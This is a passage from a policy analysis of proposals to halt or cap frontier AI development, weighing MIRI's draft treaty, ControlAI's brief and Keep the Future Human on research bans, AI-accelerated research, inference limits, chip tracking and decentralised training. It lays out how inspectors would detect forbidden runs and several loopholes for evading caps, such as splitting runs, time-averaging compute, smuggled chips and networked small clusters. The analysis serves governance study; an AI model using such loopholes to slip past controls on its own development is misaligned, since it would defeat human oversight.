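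Work on medical scans would remain legal, but an engineer doing it might find a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, and the same method might work for general AI. The draft would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain such accidental discoveries. The international division would decide which discoveries count.

Checking for banned research would rely on the fact that few people, perhaps only tens of thousands, can do it. Scher and colleagues propose that a national agency stay in touch with researchers in related fields and that inspectors interview them. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, since such methods could show that someone had done banned research.

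Scher finds precedents for several of these checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets any member request a short-notice inspection of another, which the inspected country can't refuse, although no country has ever requested one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments might also offer asylum to the family of a whistleblower who reports a secret AI project.

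Small experiments are the main gap in these limits. About half the innovations behind two leading models each took less than about 10^21 FLOP to develop, a tenth of what MIRI's draft would let anyone use without reporting it. Full-scale tests are easier to detect, but someone secretly training a model with 10^24 FLOP would not need to know whether an idea worked at 10^26.

### Precedents from nuclear secrecy

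The United States has restricted dangerous research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen, unless the government decides otherwise. Courts have not settled whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

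Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors from publishing or even using their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. The United States also treated cryptography as a weapon under its export rules until 1996.

These laws show that a democracy can restrict research for decades, but they mostly stopped knowledge from spreading while government laboratories continued the work. MIRI's plan requires the governments to stop too. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 despite nuclear secrecy, and AI knowledge is already much more widely held than nuclear knowledge was then. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a ban harder.

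A 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, is a closer precedent in one respect, because biologists there agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. But their guidelines were voluntary and let most of the field continue.

### ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI

ControlAI would restrict researchers' tools by forbidding "found systems" (AI that developers train instead of writing by hand) from playing a major role in improving other AI. Critics point out that nearly all useful AI is a found system, but the rule would forbid only this one use. Companies that build AI would have to change how they work, while a hospital or a bank could keep using its AI as before.

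*Critique of The Narrow Path* argues that the term "major role" is unclear. The plan would let an AI write trivial functions, but a short program that automatically tries out different training settings might count as trivial even though it could noticeably improve a model. Many programmers also let an AI write code they could have written themselves, only more slowly. It is unclear how much time the AI would have to save before its role became major, and companies would have strong reasons to stretch the definition. The critic would prefer less burdensome rules centred on "control evaluations", which test whether developers can control a model even if it tries to cause harm.

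This was a fair criticism in 2024, and courts would still struggle with borderline cases. But AI now plays a major role in research at the leading companies, on almost any definition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

A regulator might replace the phrase with a number, such as the share of AI research that AI performs, a figure Anthropic has published for its own work. A law could limit that share, but regulators would need a standard way to calculate it, and inspectors would need access that did not depend on the company's permission.

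### How much AI is speeding up research

The best evidence about this comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

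The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying pace, could still explain the results for released models. Including unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible.

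If models are improving twice as fast overall while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains that overall progress comes from both compute and algorithms. If each used to contribute half, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

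In the formula for a fixed cap, doubling or tripling the rate of algorithmic progress cuts the time the cap lasts to a half or a third. The 4.2 years at the old threefold rate become 1.4 to 2.1 years, and the 2.6 years at the sixfold rate become 0.9 to 1.3. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might therefore last only one or two years if research continued at Anthropic's current pace.

Cotra adds that the acceleration could compound, since better models would speed up the research that produces their successors. A naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year, but this is far from certain because new ideas get harder to find.

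### Whether to restrict the AI or its experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company has a strong reason to give them more as they become more productive. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because compute for experiments is separate from compute for the final training run.

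Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and their compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If their compute also increases tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. Halving research compute would slow progress by only about a quarter, and cutting it to a hundredth would slow progress to about an eighth of its original rate. This fits the finding that only very tight limits on compute would make a dramatic difference.

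These estimates suggest that ControlAI's ban would help less than *A Narrow Path* implies. If the speed of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI's contribution would leave progress 1.2 times as fast as it was before the acceleration. On Tadepalli's view, it would still be more than 1.5 times as fast. Either way, algorithms would keep improving and a fixed cap would keep losing its effect. The ban might still prevent the much faster progress that Cotra fears, which is ControlAI's main reason for it. To make a cap last for decades, governments would also have to restrict human research or the compute available for experiments.

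MIRI's ban has the opposite weakness because most of its checks apply to people. *The Closing Window* warns that such restrictions would be far less effective if AI could do the research. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, partly because those models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much in August 2025. METR's findings show that this assumption is out of date.

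Scher expects AI doing research to be harder to detect than human researchers, particularly if small models on ordinary computers can do the work. But people would object less to constant surveillance of an AI than of a scientist. Inspectors could read what AI models in large data centres produce and look for banned research, or allow the chips to run only approved models.

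## Whether running and refining existing models can be capped

AI could become more capable even if all new training runs stopped, because people could still give existing models more computation to work with or train them a little further.

### How a finished model improves

The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries again if they fail. This uses more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

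A user can also run many attempts in parallel. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including a correct one. The user then needs a way to identify the correct attempt, such as a program that runs the code or checks the proof. Tools also help with checking, since an agent that can run its own code finds out at once whether it works.

In an agent team, several copies of a model divide up a job. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* attributes many of the gains from these teams to their use of more tokens. Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a chat.

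Unlike these methods, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. It also teaches the model to make good use of long reasoning, so gains from training are hard to separate from gains from longer reasoning.

### How much each method adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models with small and large token budgets. *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that the leading models' time horizon on hacking exercises rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI defines the time horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. About 8% of the exercises were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model soon stopped improving as its token budget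 grew, probably because it had no way to check its answers.

A regulator who tested a model with the small budget would therefore badly underestimate what it can do, especially on long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, published in October 2025. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built on, and asked how much better the reasoning model would have done if both had used the same number of tokens.

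| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This is one pair of models from one company, but it suggests that a limit on running models would restrain reasoning models more than a limit on refining them.

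Researchers use the "compute-equivalent gain" to compare such gains with training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines a method's gain as 10 if it matches the old method's results with a tenth of the training compute. Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that 100 times more inference helps about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. An online version, *How well does RL scale*, adds an educated guess that 100 times more training compute is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference or a million times more reinforcement learning. If so, a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if its owner used a thousand times as much compute on each answer.

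Few users would pay that much at first, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. It also argues that longer answers do not prove that reinforcement learning has taught a model little, because harder tasks often need more steps.

OpenAI's recent history also suggests that refinement matters. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from post-training.

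### What each plan limits

| Plan | Running a model | Refining a model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | At most 10^20 FLOP/s per system | Counts towards the total cap of 10^27 FLOP |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Largely free for existing models, though inspectors monitor large clusters | At most 10^23 FLOP per run |
| ControlAI's brief | Data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s need a licence | Applications need a licence, with closer review if they make the model much more capable |

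Aguirre said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that reasoning models make compute limits "a little bit more complicated" but do not make them unworkable, because governments can count both kinds of computation.

MIRI's draft leaves a wider gap because its definition of frontier methods excludes those that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Yet Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, warn that an innovation that made much better use of inference would be a major risk to the agreement.

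ControlAI's rule covers such methods if they make a model significantly more capable, but it could be expensive to apply. A "harness" is the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working in a loop. The Watershed's *Turing Police* suggests that a good harness might make the fairly limited Gemma 4 nearly equal to a much more powerful model that the law would regulate. Regulators might then have to vet almost every serious application, since they could not tell from the model alone what it would do.

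### Ten million copies under one cap

A model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter (one it uses to process that token), so a model with 10^11 active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, it could process 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, which is enough for ten million copies working at 50 tokens a second each.

| Limit | FLOP/s | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
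|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1,600 |
| ControlAI's compute licence | 10^17 | 10,000 |
| Aguirre's reporting threshold | 10^18 | 100,000 |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^20 | 10 million |

These are upper bounds, because chips running a model rarely reach full speed. Even so, the cap is very loose. A billion tokens, about what AISI's estimate implies for a long professional job, would use only two seconds of what the cap allows.

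A single copy of a model needs about a hundredth of an H100, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s matters only when many copies count as one system. The big providers already have far more than that across all their customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, about twenty times the cap.

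Keep the Future Human describes an AI system as "connected neural networks and other software". The accounting rule in its appendix is more exact, because it counts every computation that could have changed an output. Under this rule, ten million copies answering ten million unrelated customers are separate systems. If the same copies send their findings to a coordinator that writes one report, the computation done by all of them counts toward that report.

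Many cases fall in between. Suppose a million copies work on separate problems but can all read and add to a shared notebook. One copy's note could change what another does next, so all their computation would count unless someone could show that the notes made no difference. *Keep the Future Human* deliberately puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude computation from the count.

As with distillation, a company could still get round the rule by putting a human editor between two teams of AIs and treating the teams as separate. Because the rule divides the computation behind an output by the time since the previous output, a system could also run at twice the cap for an hour, wait another hour before answering, and average exactly the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s.

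Enforcing the cap through hardware would close the second loophole but might not close the first. Aguirre suggests letting each chip connect only to other chips on an approved list. That would limit the size of a cluster, but agents can cooperate by sending each other text over an ordinary internet connection. Developers may not know which copies are cooperating. Ord counts 1,200 OpenAI agents as a "swarm", although they were supposed to be undergoing separate evaluations.

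In his recent posts, Ord asks, among other questions, how the power of such swarms grows with their size. Until someone answers this, nobody can say whether ten million cooperating copies are safe, or only ten thousand.

### How much refinement 10^23 FLOP buys

MIRI's limit on post-training is easier to compare with real projects. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* gives the H800 a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of that speed. The same assumptions give rough figures for other runs.

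| Reinforcement learning run | Chip-hours | Estimated FLOP | Within MIRI's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 (H800) | 1.8–7.1 × 10^22 | Probably |
| Khatri and colleagues' largest | 100,000 (GB200) | 0.5–1.8 × 10^23 | Uncertain |
| Ten times R1-Zero | 1 million (H800) | 1.8–7.1 × 10^23 | No |

The second row assumes 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Khatri and colleagues also put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining compute, which would be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the cap. The third row shows the size of a single step at the frontier, where OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

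The cap would therefore allow, with inspectors' approval, roughly the amount of refinement that first turned a chatbot into a reasoning model, and would forbid most of what came later. If a developer now devotes a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP compute budget to reinforcement learning, it uses 100 times the cap.

The cap would also restrict some kinds of training much more than others. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, so the cap allows about 10^11 tokens of training. That is enough for over ten million attempts at maths problems if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, but only about 2,500 attempts at tasks that take 50 million tokens. Training an existing model to do very long tasks would therefore be difficult unless someone found a more efficient method.

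The draft applies the limit to each run, but its definition of a run leaves unclear whether several runs on one model count together. Runs under 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so a developer could try to split a large project into many small runs. The result also depends on more than the amount of computation. Khatri and colleagues raised the highest score their method could approach from 52% to 61% by calculating one layer of the model more precisely.

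### Stopping before the dangerous model exists

Leaving inference unrestricted makes sense only if no existing model is dangerous to run, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on halting early. They say limits on training would not be enough if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by being used, or if it could do much of the work of AI research. A model of the second kind could find more efficient algorithms and so undo the limits on hardware.

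Inspectors can detect forbidden training fairly easily, because a large run keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks. Dangerous inference is harder to detect because it may look exactly like harmless inference. A model designing a better training method uses chips in much the same way as one writing a school essay, and only the text shows the difference. Governments would therefore have to read what people ask their AI, or have another AI read it. Many companies already watch for customers trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. They expect monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improve.

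Copies on private hardware would be even harder to cap. The sixteen H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could run hundreds of copies of a capable model whose weights had leaked.

### Whether that point has passed

The best evidence that existing models can now do much of the work of AI research is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Claude also writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopts, according to a company figure cited in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

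That figure exaggerates the effect on research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of researchers' work, experiments also need chips, and some progress comes from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. METR's lowest estimate was similar, and Tadepalli gives AI less of the credit than METR does.

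METR's central estimate deserves more weight than the essay's because METR saw internal data. The leading companies' internal models have probably passed Scher and colleagues' second test, though not by enough to convince everyone. The evidence that they have passed the first test is weaker. A model that can complete a 14-hour hacking exercise could do serious damage, but the exercise does not show that it could cause a catastrophe on its own.

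A halt that began now would therefore need some control over inference, at least for the strongest models. As long as only a few companies hold these models' weights, inspectors could focus on those companies' data centres and leave ordinary users alone. MIRI's draft allows its technical body to limit how fast chips run, and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. It does not specify which uses of an existing model should be illegal.

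### Telling inference from training

With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore fit slow cables that let a data centre run models but not train them, and they would not need to read any private data to do so.

Reinforcement learning makes this less reliable because most of it is inference. In Khatri and colleagues' set-up, one group of chips generates answers while another uses them to update the model. An inspector who saw only the first group might think those chips were running an ordinary chatbot service. The regular arrival of new weights on those chips is one clue that they are not. Inspectors could check that the weights stay the same, for example by rerunning a sample of declared work, but the method would have to protect customers' data and work on every kind of chip.

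Even a perfect test for whether a data centre is running inference or training would not show how the model's outputs are used. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* points out that a model given extra inference might produce training data for its successor, leading to very rapid progress. The data centre would be running only inference, while the forbidden training took place somewhere else.

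### Predicting the gains

Regulators would also need to know how much better a model will become before they approve more refinement. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of maths problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the compute for reinforcement learning, C, increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run accurately predicted the score at 100,000.

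That is only a doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that predictions are highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning, the skills that matter most for AI research. A request for permission to increase compute tenfold would go well beyond the tested range. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better in small runs can do worse in large ones, so a forecast for one method is of little use in predicting how another will perform.

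The effects of longer reasoning and larger teams also have to be forecast. AISI is trying to predict how models will perform with very large budgets from tests with small ones, and lists the problem as open. To be useful for a cap, such a method would have to predict results for new models at ten or a hundred times the tested budget, including on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

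## Whether chips can be found and watched, and training kept in one place

To enforce any limit on the computation used to train or run models, inspectors must know where the chips are and what they are running. Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, gather them in monitored sites and check what they run. Each step depends on the ones before it, because inspectors can't check what runs in a data centre that nobody has declared, even if they can tell training from inference perfectly.

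| Step | In use by December 2026 | Optional or demonstrated | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, satellite images | – | Compulsory registers, checked by foreign inspectors |
| Track new chips | Export controls, sellers' checks on customers | Location software that customers can install | Inspectors at chip factories, compulsory location checks |
| Gather them | Cloud computing, which lets people use distant chips | – | Moving small clusters into declared sites |
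| Check what they run | Security cameras, AI companies' own monitoring | Recognising training from power use, rerunning declared work | Metered licences, approved connections, attested training |

### Finding the chips that already exist

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations and power lines that supply this much electricity, and the heat the chips give off. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

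Some other industries use as much power as large data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* compares the largest planned data centres, at over a gigawatt each, with aluminium smelters in the Gulf. Scher and colleagues would therefore send inspectors to smelters and desalination plants to check that nobody had turned them into data centres.

Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. To find clusters this small, governments could compare what owners declare with the sales records of chipmakers, server companies and distributors, and interview the technicians who install the equipment. They could also offer to buy chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to a monitored site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts. It also suggests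 verifying the design of data centres, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do for nuclear plants. This could reveal a hidden room full of chips.

MIRI's draft treaty gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but in the appendix MIRI expects the smallest clusters to take two years. MIRI also calculates there how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the treaty's limits. The last column shows how long each would take, at the same speeds, to reach the lower limit for models that predate the treaty.

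| Cluster size (H100s) | Registered by | Time to 10^24 FLOP (new model) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (existing model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 73 days |

The schedule is just fast enough for new models, because inspectors would register most clusters shortly before their owners could finish a forbidden run. It is much too slow for existing models, since the owner of 100 chips could break the lower limit about eight times before inspectors registered them. Scher and colleagues want governments to start looking for clusters above 1,000 H100s before the treaty takes effect, but this would not help with smaller clusters.

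A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours of the coalition's decision to inspect. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year. That may be enough for large sites, but it is very few for a country with thousands of small clusters, so inspectors would need good information about where to go.

### How long a limit of sixteen chips would work

An H100 chip performs 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins, and five years to reach the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP.

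MIRI's own figures of a week and two years assume that developers use 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and reach 50% of the chip's top speed. The limit's protection therefore varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on how a developer trains.

It also shrinks as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the limit would have to fall to 16 ÷ 3^t chips after t years to give the same protection. It would drop below one chip after about two and a half years (log 16 ÷ log 3).

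| Years after the limit begins | Limit that gives the original protection | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10^24 FLOP model from year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 chips | 5 years |
| 1 | 5.3 chips | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.8 chips | 7 months |
| 3 | 0.6 chips | 10 weeks |

At a sixfold rate, the limit would drop below one chip in about a year and a half.

Better hardware causes a similar problem. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that as chips get faster, a fixed limit on speed will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single chips. Governments would then have to regulate equipment that many more people own, or raise the limit and accept the risk. MIRI's draft already covers gaming chips if their owner could use them for AI and their combined speed is above the limit. It would also let the coalition restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

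### Tracking new chips

New chips are easiest to count at the factory. Most AI chips come from a type of production line that probably exists at only two or three plants, and two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. This memory also helps inspectors tell an AI chip from a phone chip. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside each other's former missile factories, where they could weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them. MIRI's draft would put similar checks on chip factories and halt production of AI chips at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

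China is developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. A treaty that included China would cover its factories, but Aguirre's early steps would not, because they depend mainly on companies that do business in the United States and on American-made chips. The longer governments wait, the more computing power may be outside those companies' control.

Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which the smuggler might be "our customers' customers' customer".

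The hearing also showed how a check on a known buyer can fail. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia tried to inspect chips it had shipped to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company buying billions of dollars' worth. The computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Huang said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales to the company. Nvidia has not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Unlike Nvidia, treaty inspectors would have a legal right to open the boxes, but they would still need to know that the boxes existed.

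Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A data centre with 100,000 of them running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^26 FLOP, today's benchmark for the frontier, in about a month. The number of chips whose location is uncertain is therefore large compared with the number a frontier training run needs. The estimate is not evidence of a secret frontier project, because many of these chips are probably scattered among different buyers.

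A chip's location also does not show who is using it. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use the internet to access American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Governments would therefore also need cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as ControlAI's compute licence requires.

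### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message from a server whose location is known. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the chip's answer arrives within four milliseconds of the server's message, the round trip was at most 1,200 km, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. A slow reply proves much less, since internet congestion also causes delays.

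Nvidia has built software that works on this principle. It would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with other servers, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that it uses security features already in the chips. Nvidia announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their own chips. But installation is optional, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

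The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported chips. In March 2026 the industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is consistent with the software Nvidia has already released, but neither shows that the method would work against an uncooperative owner.

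The bill may also be weaker than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check, including location signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require the checks. In early December, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

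### Controls inside the chip

Aguirre would build more of the enforcement into the chips. Many phones already use cryptography to block software their maker has not approved and to lock out anyone but their owner. The same kind of cryptography could put an AI chip under the control of Aguirre's remote governor.

With a metered licence, the chips stop once they have performed a set amount of computation. For example, 1,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed would use up a licence for 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours. If the governor suspected a violation, it could refuse to renew the licence, and the cluster would stop within that time.

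The chips could also enforce Aguirre's lists of approved connections and prove cryptographically how a developer trained a model, which is known as attested training. The proof would cover only the chips that produced it, so regulators would also have to treat any large model without such a proof as suspect.

Nobody yet relies on these controls to enforce a limit on AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough to deter a capable government from tampering would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might take only months. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025, so they thought the same estimate applied from then. Adding the controls to existing chips might take another year or two, and governments would have to find those chips first.

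Inspectors could start with simpler methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it highly feasible for countries to jointly monitor the gates and perimeters of data centres within two years, so that nobody secretly adds or removes chips. Data centres already have fences and cameras, though foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites around the world with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

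Military and intelligence data centres are harder to monitor. MIRI's draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to them and rely more on automated checks. Those checks are the least developed part of the system, and a secret government project would probably be in one of these data centres.

### Training spread over many sites

A cluster limit works best if a large training run has to take place on chips that are close together, as it usually does. Each group of chips trains a copy of the model on different data, and after every step the groups combine their updates so that the copies stay identical. *Agora* (2026) explains that the chips exchange so much data that communication can take longer than calculation.

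Internet connections make this far worse, since they carry 100 to 1,000 times less data per second than the connections inside a data centre, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*. Pluralis develops decentralised training and argues that the obstacle can be overcome. For a model with 72 billion parameters and a two-byte update for each, one full exchange is 144 gigabytes and takes 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Exchanging after every step would leave the chips idle nearly all the time.

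Developers reduce this idle time by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. If each site computed for an hour between full exchanges, its chips would be idle for about a quarter of the time. Compressing the updates tenfold would cut this to 3%. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and compression loses information, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

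Hardware failures add to the difficulty. Meta's training of Llama 3 in ordinary data centres was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and volunteers in a network can also leave whenever they choose.

Developers have nevertheless trained fairly large models this way. *Covenant-72B* (2026) compares its run with two others. The compute estimates below assume the usual six operations per parameter per training token.

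| Run | Parameters | Who could take part | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved members | 6 × 10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved members | Still training in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone | 4 × 10^23, if it used a trillion tokens like INTELLECT-1 |

Covenant-72B's developers report it performs about as well as comparable models trained in ordinary data centres. They suspect the remaining differences come mainly from the training data and recipe, not the slow connections. If so, the loss of efficiency at this size is modest.

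Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the computation used in decentralised training runs has been growing about twentyfold a year. According to the paper, decentralised training is technically feasible at the frontier, but its developers are unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade. That is reassuring for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but much less so for MIRI's cap of 10^24, which is only about two and a half times the estimated training compute of Covenant-72B. At the recent growth rate, a decentralised run would pass MIRI's cap within four months of that model.

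Large companies could also spread a training run over several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate challenge from training by online communities. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use over 800 megawatts, so inspectors could find them easily. They would mainly have to recognise that the sites were working on the same model and add up their computation.

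Small sites are the greater worry because they can be combined. One cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but ten such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would need six months. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. To enforce that rule, inspectors would have to watch for unusual chip purchases and unusual traffic between sites, and would depend heavily on whistleblowers.

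MIRI would restrict research into decentralised training because each improvement makes it possible to train a given model on smaller or more distant clusters, which are harder to find. But the developers of Covenant-72B and other models have already published their methods, so a ban on further research could only keep those methods from getting much better.

### How much would stay hidden

Scher and colleagues are optimistic about finding most of the world's chips because a small number of large data centres hold the vast majority. Plan A similarly expects inspectors to find 98.5% of them. On this view, a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors missed, and a large one would involve too many people to stay secret for long.

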